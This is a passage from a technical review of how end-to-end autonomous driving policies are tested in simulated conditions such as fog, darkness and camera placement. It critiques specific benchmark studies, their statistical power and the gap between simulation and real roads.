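| Trained on the original expert | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
| Trained on the LEAD expert | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
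| Three target points | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

Changing the expert accounts for more than half of the improvement on Longest6 v2 but only about a quarter on Bench2Drive, possibly because mistakes have more time to accumulate on Longest6 v2's longer routes. The new expert drove about as well as the old one, scoring 96.8 on Bench2Drive compared with 97.0, and both scored 73 on Longest6 v2. The student therefore improved because the new demonstrations were easier to imitate.

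The experiment changed visibility and uncertainty together, so it doesn't show how much of the 11.5-point gain on Longest6 v2 came from hiding information and how much from slower, more careful driving. Training students on two more experts, each with only one of the changes, would separate the two effects.

The final student, TFv6, was trained on 73 hours of data instead of 40. With three cameras, lidar, radar and a larger image network, it scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive and 62 on Longest6 v2, compared with 85.1 and 22 for SimLingo. A version with six cameras, no other sensors and a smaller image network scored 91.6 and 43, so TFv6's results don't depend entirely on lidar, which CARLA's weather doesn't affect.

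Even with better demonstrations, TFv6 performed poorly on long routes in Town13, a town excluded from its training. Its driving score there was 2.65, compared with 1.08 for TFv5 and 36.3 for PDM-Lite. Although it scored higher than TFv5, it completed less of each route, 39.7% compared with 50.2%.

Pre-training with LEAD's simulated data raised scores on recorded real driving, from 85.4 to 86.4 on one NAVSIM benchmark and from 28.3 to 31.4 on a harder version. The pre-training used the simulator's object labels but not the expert's driving, so these results don't show whether a more cautious expert helps on real roads.

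### Learning from the camera view without a teacher

In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called Alberti without a privileged teacher. They used self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the policy drive among one another. Alberti receives four small camera images, which show other road users as plain coloured boxes without textures or lighting. For comparison, they trained two policies on lists of nearby vehicles and lanes taken from the simulator's state. These lists contain much the same information as a drawn map. One policy's list leaves out quantities that Alberti doesn't receive, such as other vehicles' speeds.

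All three trained for 50 billion steps on CARLA's road maps. The researchers then tested them on those maps and on road layouts from Waymo's recorded driving, redrawn in the same plain style. The table gives the rates at normal traffic density.

| Input | CARLA: collisions | CARLA: red lights run | Waymo: collisions | Waymo: left the road | Waymo: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 0.043 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 72% |
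| Reduced state | 0.037 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.143 | 59% |
| Camera views | 0.060 | 0.058 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 86% |

On the CARLA maps, Alberti collided more often and ran about six times as many red lights, possibly because a traffic light covers only a few pixels in its images. On the Waymo layouts, it did best on every measure. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the drawing style, which makes both sets of roads look alike, whereas their raw lane measurements differ. The result is weak evidence of how Alberti would perform on real photographs, which look nothing like the training images.

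In a case much like the parked van, the researchers also moved a pedestrian along a path behind a vehicle and measured how much the pedestrian's presence changed each policy's probability of braking. Alberti's response was strongest when the pedestrian was fully visible and returned to nearly zero when the vehicle hid them. The policy with the full state kept reacting to the hidden pedestrian. The pattern was the same across 88,000 removals of road users in 16 scenes.

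In hundreds of paired runs towards blind corners with a hidden oncoming car, Alberti approached more slowly than the privileged policy and was further away when the car came into view. When the corner was empty, the privileged policy sped up, while Alberti stayed just as cautious. Alberti had learned to slow down where its view ended, which is also the right response to fog. But Pictura's images contain no fog, so Alberti's caution has not been tested in those conditions.

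### Comparisons between views

No published experiment seems to test the same trained driving policy with first-person, chase and top-down cameras. The closest studies train a separate policy for each input.

In *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* (Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues, 2020), policies learned lane changes and roundabouts among vehicles that followed recorded tracks. Averaged over three training runs, policies using a drawn top-down map succeeded in 78.7% of lane changes and 86.2% of roundabouts, compared with 77.0% and 88.6% for policies using four cameras on the car. The paper calls the top-down view "considerably better", but these results don't support that, because the cameras did slightly better on roundabouts and both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

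*Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019) detects cars and pedestrians in a front image and redraws them from above. A policy given only this top-down view couldn't predict the expert's actions. It may have failed more because the view omitted the road than because of the viewing angle.

*Online No-regret Model-Based Meta RL for Personalized Navigation* (Song, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) varied first-person, third-person and top views in CARLA, some of them in fog. But people did the driving, and the learned system gave them spoken directions based on the vehicle's state. The top view appeared in only one round, with fog and a particular vehicle, so the study can't isolate that view's effect.

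Studies in MetaDrive usually keep the view fixed. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) uses a first-person image with a small top-down picture inset. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives a vision-language model a top-down picture and gives the policy 259 numbers from the simulator's state.

Both papers also describe problems that could spoil a comparison of views. With MetaDrive's default of 100 scenarios, test seeds 10000 to 10019 produce scenarios 0 to 19, which were also in the training set. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, two groups of policies trained with identical settings differed by 11.5 percentage points in their rate of catastrophic failures. A ten-point difference between two views could therefore come from training variation alone.

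A direct test would be to train the same network separately on each of the three views, using the same image size and several training runs per view. Testing every policy on all three views would then show how well each view supports driving and how much performance drops when the view changes.

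## Designing a sweep over simulated conditions

A condition sweep is a set of tests that varies chosen conditions over fixed levels and holds the rest constant. Many of the results so far were hard to interpret because something else changed as well. The foggy runs in *WZPlanner* took place at dusk, for example, and the stormy nights in *Safe2Drive* apparently used different routes from the clear days. A tester can avoid most of these problems by working in a fixed order:

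1. Choose the factors, such as fog, light and camera height, and a few levels of each.
2. Fix the routes, the traffic, the random seeds and the software versions.
3. Run the policy in a baseline condition, usually a clear day with the original camera.
4. Change one factor at a time and rerun the same routes.
5. Combine the factors, since fog at night may be worse than the two separate effects suggest.

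Four levels of fog, three of light and three camera heights give 36 possible conditions. Changing one factor at a time takes only eight, including the baseline, but can't show whether fog impairs driving more at night.

### The first CARLA experiment

The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA included a small sweep. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their policies in one town and four weathers, then tested them in that town and a new one, in those weathers and two new ones. The table shows the percentage of successful trips in the hardest task, navigating among traffic. The modular pipeline is a conventional system with separate perception, planning and control.

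| Test condition | Modular pipeline | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 77 | 83 | 7 |
| New weather | 89 | 82 | 2 |
| New town | 24 | 38 | 2 |
| New town and new weather | 44 | 42 | 4 |

The imitation policy lost one point in new weather and 45 in the new town. Dosovitskiy and colleagues think this is because the policies had trained in several weathers but only one town, and the second town has different textures and 3D models. A factor can therefore look harmless because the training data covered it well. The new weathers, a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset, were also mild.

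The one-point loss is imprecise too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and weather set, but a success rate of 83% is impossible with 25 episodes. If they ran 25 per weather, the training weathers had 100 episodes and the new ones 50. The margin of error on the difference would then be about 13 points, so new weather could have lowered the success rate by 10 points without the test detecting it. The fall in the new town is far too large to be due to chance.

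An average over several weathers can also hide a complete failure in one of them. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CIRL*, reported five weathers separately for a policy that they trained by imitation and then refined with reinforcement learning. These are its success rates in navigation:

| Weather | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon | 92% | 95% |
| Moderate rain at noon | 96% | 52% |
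| Cloudy sunset | 96% | 85% |
| Wet, cloudy sunset | 64% | 90% |
| Hard rain at sunset | 56% | 5% |

The paper's summary figure for four of these weathers in the new town is 58%, which does not reflect the results for either cloudy noon or hard rain.

The table also shows why a sweep should combine factors. An interaction is the part of a combined effect that the separate effects don't explain:

interaction = S(both) − S(first only) − S(second only) + S(neither)

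where S is the success rate. At sunset, hard rain alone cost the policy 40 points and the new town alone cost 11, so adding the two losses predicts a success rate of 45%. The actual rate was 5%, an interaction of −40 points. Liang and colleagues attribute the failures in heavy rain mainly to how little of the road the policy could see.

### Tests that compare two outputs

Researchers who worked with recorded images in 2018 did not know the exact steering angle that a network should output for an altered image. Metamorphic testing does not require knowing the correct angle. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the original and new outputs are related as expected.

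Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *DeepTest*, applied this to steering networks from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. They added synthetic rain, fog and blur to road images, changed the brightness and contrast, and shifted or rotated the picture. The steering angle was supposed to stay nearly the same. They counted an error when

(θ − θ′)² > λ·MSE

where θ and θ′ are the angles before and after the change, MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images, and λ sets how strict the test is. They found thousands of errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, used a generative network to redraw sunny roads in rain or snow, which looks more realistic than a filter.

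A count of thousands depends on λ and on how many images the researchers altered, so it can't be converted into a crash rate. The expected relation may also be wrong, because shifting the image sideways or adding thick fog can change the correct action.

One-sided relations suit these conditions better. When the fog thickens, the policy shouldn't speed up, and when the camera moves, the planned path in metres shouldn't change. A tester can check both in a closed-loop sweep, even on routes where nothing goes wrong. Three policies in *Beyond the Leaderboard* would have failed a similar check for darkness, because the night-style edit made them plan to drive faster.

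### Choosing levels and checking the baseline

The levels of a factor are most useful when they are in physical units. For example, *SWIFT* (2026) reports a sweep of a single factor, the delay between a camera image and the resulting control command. It ran a policy 660 times on the Bench2Drive routes at each of three delays. The driving score was 75.6 at 100 milliseconds, 50.2 at 500 and 11.3 at 1,000. Another team can reproduce a 500-millisecond delay in any simulator, but can't do the same with a CARLA fog density.

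The levels should also cover the range in which driving becomes difficult. At 50 km/h, with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 30 metres to stop. An obstacle at that distance keeps 75% of its contrast when visibility is 400 metres, 56% at 200, 31% at 100 and 10% at 50. A sweep that went no lower than 200 metres would mostly test the policy on slightly pale images. The routes also need obstacles, because a policy can cross an empty road in dense fog without seeing anything.

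Before changing the weather, the tester has to check that the policy is driving from its images. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that this isn't always so in Bench2Drive. The benchmark's default controller calculates one steering angle from the policy's waypoints and another from a target point on the route. It uses the second angle whenever that angle is smaller than the first or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, the controller overrode the policy in more than half of frames.

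The researchers switched off the override and reran two policies on ten routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. They also tested a program that ignores every sensor, drives at 5 metres per second and steers towards the target point. It scored 48.6, within five points of both policies' scores under the default settings.

In a weather sweep, this fault is worse than an ordinary scoring error, because the program without sensors would steer identically in fog and sunshine and so seem perfectly robust. The score of a policy that steers mostly from the route would also drop little in fog. Including a program without sensors in the sweep shows how much of the score requires no vision.

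Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found another problem in the benchmark's comfort score. The score divides a run into one-second pieces and counts those with smooth motion, so time spent stationary counts as comfortable. Across eight policies, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. A policy that stopped when fog appeared would therefore seem to give a more comfortable ride.

The software version has to stay the same too. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), which adds a supervising layer to existing policies, also reports results for the policy AutoMoT without that layer. On held-out routes, AutoMoT scored 97.6 with one version of Bench2Drive and 87.2 with the next. Either score would be a valid baseline, but comparing foggy runs from one version with clear runs from the other could produce a difference of about ten points that isn't caused by fog.

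### Five factors in VISTA

The broadest published sweep of this type is in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, by Amir Mallak and Alaa Maalouf of the University of Haifa. They describe each driving condition by five factors:

- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other road users: cars or animals

Most policies were trained on dry summer days on rural roads with cars, then tested with up to three factors changed at once. The tests ran in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recorded drives. When the policy steers away from the recorded path, VISTA re-renders the view from the car's new position. Each run lasted at most 200 steps at 30 frames per second, and each condition had 100 runs.

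Averaged over policies, moving from rural to urban roads reduced success by 31.2%, and moving from day to night reduced it by 31.0%. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10.3%, and rain reduced it by 6.9%. The effect of changing the season ranged from 9.6% for summer to autumn to 84.6% for autumn to spring.

The next table gives each policy's success rates in per cent, followed by its computing time per decision. A convolutional network (CNN) applies small learned filters across the image. A vision transformer (ViT) divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. The last three policies put a small ViT on top of DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which are large image networks trained on general pictures, and keep the large network's weights frozen. All seven policies trained on 14 recordings.

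| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 | 7 |
| ViT | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 17 |
| ViT, 16 frames | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 | 17 |
| CNN with memory, 16 frames | 59.0 | 54.0 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 17 |
| DINO + ViT | – | 86.2 | 81.9 | 85.3 | 40 |
| CLIP + ViT | – | 86.9 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 67 |
| BLIP-2 + ViT | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 | 2,355 |

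The pretrained features made by far the largest difference, raising the ViT's average success across all the changed conditions from 57% to between 84% and 89%. *The Constant Eye* also found that a frozen general-purpose network made planners more robust to unfamiliar styles.

A new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds, and none of the pretrained policies can keep up. BLIP-2 would finish fewer than three decisions in a whole run, so the simulator must have paused for each one. A real car would keep moving while the policy computed. In *SWIFT*'s delay tests, a one-second delay reduced the success rate to 0.9%, although that was a different policy on different routes. The DINO result is more relevant to a real car, since 40 milliseconds is only slightly too slow.

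The 16-frame ViT policy scored only 61% in its own training conditions, which is lower than the single-frame ViT scored after one change. Mallak and Maalouf describe the policies that receive 16 frames as more resilient to the first change because the ViT version lost only half a point. The experiment shows that these multi-frame policies drove badly in general, but it provides little evidence about whether a short history of frames helps in the dark.

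The comparison of training data also changes two things at once. Mallak and Maalouf credit an improvement of 11.8 points to an increase from 5 to 14 recordings, but the 5 came from spring and the 14 from summer. With summer recordings only, success rose from 52.4% to 57.2%, or 4.8 points. The other seven points came from the change of season.

A separate experiment trained the BLIP-2 policy on other conditions in addition to rural days. Adding rural nights raised its success rate on urban days from 60.6% to 70.1% and lowered its success rate on rural days by less than two percentage points. With urban days added as well, its success rate on rainy urban days was 93.1%, compared with 80.7% when it was trained on rural days alone.

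### What else changed between the conditions

The detailed results for the BLIP-2 policy that trained only on dry rural days make it doubtful that the labels describe everything that changed. All of these runs are in summer:

| Condition | With cars | With animals |
|---|---|---|
| Rural, dry day | 100% | 97.3% |
| Rural, dry night | 92.1% | 86.2% |
| Urban, dry day | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| Urban, rainy day | 80.7% | 84.8% |
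| Urban, dry night | 84.8% | 86.0% |

On urban roads with cars, the policy did 24 points better at night and 20 points better in rain than in dry daylight. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make edges clearer at night, but that can't explain the improvement in rain. A simpler explanation is that the roads were different. VISTA works from recorded drives, so a night test presumably needs a drive recorded at night, possibly on another street. If the dry daytime recordings include a sharp bend, every policy will look worse in urban daylight. Mallak and Maalouf don't say whether any two conditions share a road.

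The CNN's results also fit this explanation. Its success rate fell from 100% to 41% after any single change and then hardly moved, as expected if most of the loss came from leaving familiar roads and little from night or season themselves.

The published averages match averages over 15 changed conditions plus the training condition, so the policies trained on summer days were tested on about a sixth of the possible combinations. This partial coverage affects several of the main findings.

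Rain appears only on urban summer days, so it is a single change only for a policy trained on dry urban days. The only such policy in the detailed results uses BLIP-2 features and was trained on three conditions. It scored 93.1% in rain, 6.9 points below a perfect score, so the 7% figure for rain seems to come from this one strong policy, while the 31% figure for night is an average that includes weak ones. A BLIP-2 policy trained only on rural days lost 7.9 points on rural nights, so rain and night may be about equally hard.

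Mallak and Maalouf also conclude that training on winter snow protects best against a single change, with a success rate of 98%. But only one of the listed conditions, a snowy rural day with animals, differs from a snowy rural day with cars in a single factor. In the same comparison, the policy trained on summer days was tested at night and on urban roads.

The largest seasonal losses probably come from policies with very little training data. The only listed policy trained on autumn days had one recording, and the one trained on spring days had five. These two policies would account for the 84.6% loss from autumn to spring and the 81.0% loss from a spring day to a summer night. Lack of data can't fully explain the losses, because the autumn policy averaged 51.5% over its changed conditions, more than the spring policy's 45.4%. The particular roads may matter more than the season.

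The study doesn't include fog. A full run lasts 6.7 seconds, enough for a car at 50 km/h to cover about 93 metres. That is long enough to expose a policy that can't hold its lane, but it leaves little time for junctions or pedestrians. The meaning of the percentages is also unclear, because 60.6% can't be the share of successes in 100 runs. They may be averages over several batches, or the average share of each run completed. In the latter case, a car that left its lane after four seconds would still score about 60%.

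The ranking of policies is more reliable than the ranking of conditions. The policies trained on the same summer recordings all drove the same routes with the same seeds, so differences between roads affect all of them.

### How many runs a sweep needs

The five factors have 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 combinations, although a few, such as snow in summer, are hardly worth testing. At 100 runs each, the full set would take 9,600 runs. Computing the decisions would take about 21 hours with the DINO policy and 52 days with BLIP-2 on the same hardware.

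Even 100 runs per condition are too few for moderate effects. To detect a fall in success from p₁ to p₂, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, n is 196, so in round numbers 200. With only 100 runs, the test would miss such a fall about half the time. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of runs.

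Repeated runs of the same route aren't fully independent, because a policy that fails at one junction may fail there with every random seed. Suppose a tester runs ten routes with ten seeds each, and outcomes on the same route have a correlation of 0.5. The 100 runs then provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Adding routes therefore usually provides more information than adding seeds.

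A paired design can reduce the number of runs needed. The tester runs each route and seed once in clear air and once in fog, then counts the pairs in which only one run succeeded. Pairs in which both runs had the same result don't affect the comparison. The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed to detect a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%.

| Pairs that fail only in fog | Pairs that fail only in clear air | Pairs needed |
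|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 80 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 18% | 8% | 200 |

In the last row, paired runs are no more alike than unpaired runs, so pairing doesn't help. This can happen in a closed loop when traffic reacts to the policy. Running the baseline twice with the same seeds shows how often pairs disagree even when the weather stays the same.

Pairing runs does not make up for having very few routes. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, TransFuser++ improved by three routes out of ten. Even if no other route changed, a three-to-zero split would occur by chance one time in four, counting both directions. With ten pairs, the smallest change that would pass the usual 5% threshold is six routes, all in the same direction.

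Mallak and Maalouf also use paired tests, but they compare different policies under the same condition. These tests can show which policy drives better at night. Measuring how much night worsens a policy's driving requires pairs of runs on the same road that differ only in lighting.

A sweep also makes many comparisons at once. If a tester makes 15 independent comparisons at the 5% level and nothing has a real effect, the probability of at least one false alarm is 54%. Mallak and Maalouf control that risk with the Holm correction, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With 15 comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/15, the next below 0.05/14, and so on until one fails.

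### Testing only some of the combinations

A partial design uses a subset of the combinations, chosen in advance. In a pairwise design, every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. The five VISTA factors need only 12 conditions, because the two largest factors have 4 × 3 = 12 pairs of levels and the same 12 conditions can cover all the other pairs. At 200 runs per condition, this reduces the sweep from 19,200 runs to 2,400. The sweep will include night with snow, but may never include night, snow and an urban road together.

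Finding a failure is easier with such a design than identifying its cause. Suppose a tester has three factors (fog, darkness and a raised camera) and can afford four of the eight combinations: each change alone and all three together. The natural estimate of fog's effect is the average of the two foggy conditions minus the average of the other two. Now suppose that success on a clear day is 95%, fog and darkness each cost 10 points, the raised camera costs 5, and darkness with a raised camera costs an extra 20. The success rates are

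- fog only: 85%
- darkness only: 85%
- raised camera only: 90%
- all three: 50%

The estimated effect of fog is (85 + 50)/2 − (85 + 90)/2 = −20 points, twice the true effect, because it includes half of the interaction between darkness and camera height. Adding a run with darkness and the raised camera but no fog would reveal the error.

An adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next condition. To find the visibility at which success falls below 80%, a tester can start with a range of 50 to 400 metres, test the midpoint, and keep the half in which success crosses 80%. Five steps narrow the range to about 11 metres. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* used a simpler search, starting with the strongest alteration and weakening it step by step. The Munich researchers also ran more of the cheaper tests, with 298 on recorded images and 298 with the car's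 hardware connected to a test bench, compared with 119 in the real car.

Both searches assume that a policy that copes with one level will cope with every milder one, but this may not hold for fog. A policy could recognise dense fog and slow down but drive through moderate fog at full speed, making moderate fog the most dangerous level. Testing a few widely spaced levels first would reveal this.

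When there are many factors, a program can fit a statistical model to the results and next test conditions where the model predicts failure or is most uncertain. This finds failures with far fewer runs than a grid, but the share of runs that fail isn't a failure rate, because the search deliberately favors conditions likely to cause failure. The worst result is also partly bad luck. If all 96 conditions had a true success rate of 90%, the lowest score would typically be about 82% in 100 runs per condition. Testers should repeat the worst cases with new seeds before drawing conclusions about them.

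### What Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive vary

*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used closed-loop benchmark in these studies, but it doesn't vary weather separately from other conditions. It defines 44 traffic scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a blocked lane, and gives each one five routes that differ in both weather and town. If a policy fails only on the foggy route, the cause could be the fog, the road layout or the surrounding traffic. The official training data covers 23 kinds of weather almost evenly, including fog, so policies trained on it have presumably seen most of the test weather.

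The routes are short because penalties multiply, which makes driving scores vary widely on long routes with several infractions. In an example from Jia and colleagues, three runs each cover 90% of a route but run zero, one and two red lights, and they score 90, 63 and 44. Their original results have no error bars, and a route counts as zero if the simulator crashed on it. In a weather sweep, that rule could make a rendering fault in one weather look like a driving failure, so a tester should report such crashes separately.

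*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic set-up, but one adds an unfamiliar element. The 17 types of change include animals in place of pedestrians, stickers on stop signs and completely blocked roads. None involves fog, lighting or camera placement, but a weather sweep needs the same kind of pairs.

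The success rates of seven learned policies, each run with three seeds, fell by an average of 22.8% of their original values. SimLingo, for instance, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. The measured drop depends heavily on the choice of score, since TCP, an older camera policy, lost 20% of its successes but less than 1% of its driving score.

Pairing let the researchers trace some failures to a single object. TransFuser++ handled some of the ordinary construction sites, but its combined score fell to zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0, which receives exact object positions from the simulator, saw its score fall from 100 to zero when they removed the traffic cones and left the sign. Both policies had learned to react to the usual markers of a construction site rather than to the obstacle itself.

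Gerstenecker and colleagues also ran a rule-based expert with privileged input on every route. It succeeded on 97% of the ordinary routes and 95% of the changed ones, so the changes hadn't made the routes impossible. This check would be less informative in fog, because an expert that knows the position of a hidden car can drive safely at any visibility, even if a camera couldn't have detected the car in time. A fair expert for fog would have to ignore everything beyond the visible range, much as the LEAD expert ignores road users outside the student's view.

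Fail2Drive's code is open, so a tester could rerun its 100 ordinary routes at several measured visibilities. Pairing each route's clear run with its run at a given visibility would give 100 pairs, enough to detect a ten-point fall in success rate if the fog almost never turned a failure into a success. Otherwise, the tester would need more routes.

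## What a sweep result shows about driving on real roads

Suppose a well-designed sweep finds that a policy completes 95% of its routes on a clear day and 94% in simulated fog with a visibility of 100 metres. Anyone who concludes that the policy is safe in real fog is relying on four premises:

1. The simulated image resembles the real one in whatever the policy uses to drive.
2. The simulator changes everything that fog changes on a real road, and nothing else.
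3. The score measures safety.
4. The tested levels cover what the car will meet.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) describes two ways that inferring real-road performance from simulation can go wrong. A simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence because it misses real failures, while one that produces failures that wouldn't happen on the road creates false alarms.

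A review of 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality found that 107 compared sensor data or perception and 96 compared driving behaviour, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Most of this research therefore shows how closely a simulator resembles the real world, but provides little evidence of whether a test in it gives the correct result.

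### The same policy on a street and in a simulator

*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt a 450-metre residential street in Munich inside CARLA from a recorded drive. A small steering network modelled on DAVE-2 then drove the street at a fixed 20 km/h in a real car, in CARLA with its ordinary images, and in CARLA with images rendered by Gaussian splatting from the recording. It made three runs in each setup.

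| | Real street | Splatted images | Ordinary CARLA images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Route completed | 100% | 100% | 20–23% |
| Path outside the driving corridor | 0% | 67% | – |
| Average steering jitter (rad/s) | 1.17 | 0.87 | – |

With ordinary CARLA images, the network left the road twice and hit a car once, each time after 90 to 105 metres. Three runs are very few, but failures this close together are unlikely to be bad luck. The network could drive on the real street but failed on CARLA's rendering of it. A fog sweep with those images would have been useless for this policy, which already failed in clear air.

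With the splatted images, the simulator's verdict matched the real one, but the car still took a different path. Two thirds of the simulated path lay outside the corridor, by about half a metre on average, and the steering was smoother than on the real street. On a road narrowed by parked cars, a difference of half a metre can be enough to make the car scrape one.

*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a broader claim for this kind of rendering. It treats the simulator's fidelity as confirmed because three policies had very similar open-loop errors on real and splatted images. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the open-loop test uses viewpoints on the recorded path, where splatting works best, and a policy that relies on its past speed would have a similar error however poor the images were.

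Some developers now generate the images with a world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after each action. *X-World 1.6* (2026) uses one for both testing and training. It reports that road testers noticed better driving after the training, but gives no measurements from the road.

Small cars make physical comparisons cheaper. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) used them to study whether test results transfer between virtual and physical driving. In *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a miniature car completed all four routes on a physical track after its network had trained on real drives plus simulated images translated to look real. A network trained only on real drives completed fewer. This shows that simulated images can be useful for training, but not whether a simulated test predicts a physical one. Lambertenghi and colleagues also point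 out that success at miniature scale doesn't establish that a full-size car would succeed.

*Sim2Val* (2025) may offer the most useful approach for a company that already tests on roads. It took events such as junctions, bends and stops from road tests of an end-to-end policy. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the policy drive for eight seconds. Measures such as lane-centring error correlated strongly between the car and the simulator.

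A strong correlation doesn't mean that the two values are equal, since a simulator could be too lenient by the same amount every time. But a tester can correct for this with a control variate:

estimate = R − c·(S_paired − S_all)

R is the average result of the road drives, S_paired is the average for the same drives in simulation, and S_all is the average over many more simulated drives. The constant c depends on how strongly the road and simulated results are correlated. If the simulator is too lenient by a constant amount, both simulated averages shift equally and the error cancels out. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the estimate falls at best to 1 − ρ² of its original value. With ρ = 0.7, the variance can fall by about half, which is the same reduction as doubling the number of road drives.

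The method still needs road drives in the condition being tested, because a correlation measured in clear air may not hold in fog. *Sim2Val* selected its events by road layout and manoeuvre, and Jannussi and colleagues didn't vary the weather. To test simulated fog directly, researchers could drive a car towards a dummy vehicle in real or artificial fog of measured visibility, repeat the approach in simulation, and compare the distances at which the policy starts to brake. Only three of the 235 studies in the review used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray.

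### DriveE2E's rebuilt intersections

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) went further than most in copying real places into CARLA. They rebuilt 15 intersections in Beijing, including lane markings, traffic lights and nearby buildings. They extracted 800 traffic scenes from 100 hours of video recorded by cameras high above the road. The scenes cover six kinds of weather and times of day from morning to night. For each scene, they set CARLA's sun and weather to match the light and weather reported by a weather service.

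The paper estimates that the lane layouts match satellite images by 91%, the surrounding buildings by 50%, and the light and weather by up to 97%, but it doesn't explain how the last figure was calculated. The fog match at a particular intersection could be quite poor, because a weather service can report fog over a whole district and CARLA's fog density isn't a visibility in metres. The published results are broken down by manoeuvre and not by weather, so they don't yet show how any policy performs in fog.

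To measure the gap between simulated and real images, Yu and colleagues trained an object detector on their simulated data. It scored 0.632 on simulated vehicles but 0.129 on real ones in nuScenes. The same detector scored 0.591 on nuScenes when trained on that dataset. They attribute most of the drop to differences between the cameras, such as resolution, compression and image processing, and note that such gaps also occur between two real cars. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changes the cameras, the city and the rendering together, so it cannot separate their effects.

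The paper also concludes that DriveE2E preserves the relative performance of models. The experiment can't show this, because it tests only one type of detector and a ranking needs at least two.

The obvious next step would be a closed-loop comparison with the real intersections, but Yu and colleagues haven't made one because real traffic never repeats itself and installing the policies in a car would take a lot of engineering. DriveE2E is a more realistic test than hand-made scenarios, but nobody has yet checked its results against driving on real roads.

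### What fog changes besides the picture

Real fog often leaves the road damp, but CARLA's weather settings don't change tyre grip. Suppose a policy travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and detects a stopped car 55 metres ahead. If it reacts in one second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops in about 53 metres and passes the test. If a damp road allows only 4 metres per second squared, the same policy, given the same images, hits the car at about 39 km/h.

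Other drivers change their behaviour in fog too. CARLA moves its traffic using the simulator's exact positions, so a following car can brake in time for a vehicle that a real driver couldn't have seen, which hides the danger of being hit from behind. DriveE2E has the opposite problem, because its other vehicles repeat their recorded tracks and can't brake for the policy. In one failure that Yu and colleagues show, the planner VAD pulled away too slowly and a car behind drove into it. A human driver would probably have braked. A policy that slows down sharply for fog could therefore look safe in ordinary CARLA traffic and dangerous among replayed traffic, regardless of how safe it would be on a real road.

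The simulator can also change things that it shouldn't. Jia and colleagues found rendering faults in CARLA while recording the Bench2Drive training data, and removed the bad clips by hand. A tester who runs thousands of foggy routes also has to check for such faults, at least in the runs where the policy fails. In simulators built from recorded drives, changing the weather may also change the street, as probably happened in the five-factor study.

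Scenes rebuilt from recordings can also lack some of the traffic, because the recording car doesn't see vehicles hidden behind others. Yu and colleagues imitated this by deleting every road user that the test car's cameras couldn't see. VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9, while the score of TCP, an older policy, fell from 48.5 to 46.7. The differences are small, but when fog shortens the view further, hidden road users are the ones that matter most.

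### A planner that sees nothing

AD-MLP is a small network that receives the car's past motion and no images. In the VR-Drive comparison of moved cameras, as Hashimoto and colleagues reproduce it, AD-MLP has a mean error of 0.29 metres, while no camera policy has an error below 0.48 metres in any camera position. AD-MLP also appears perfectly robust, since its error and its collision rate of 0.19% are the same in all six positions, but they would also be the same if fog kept the cameras from recording anything.

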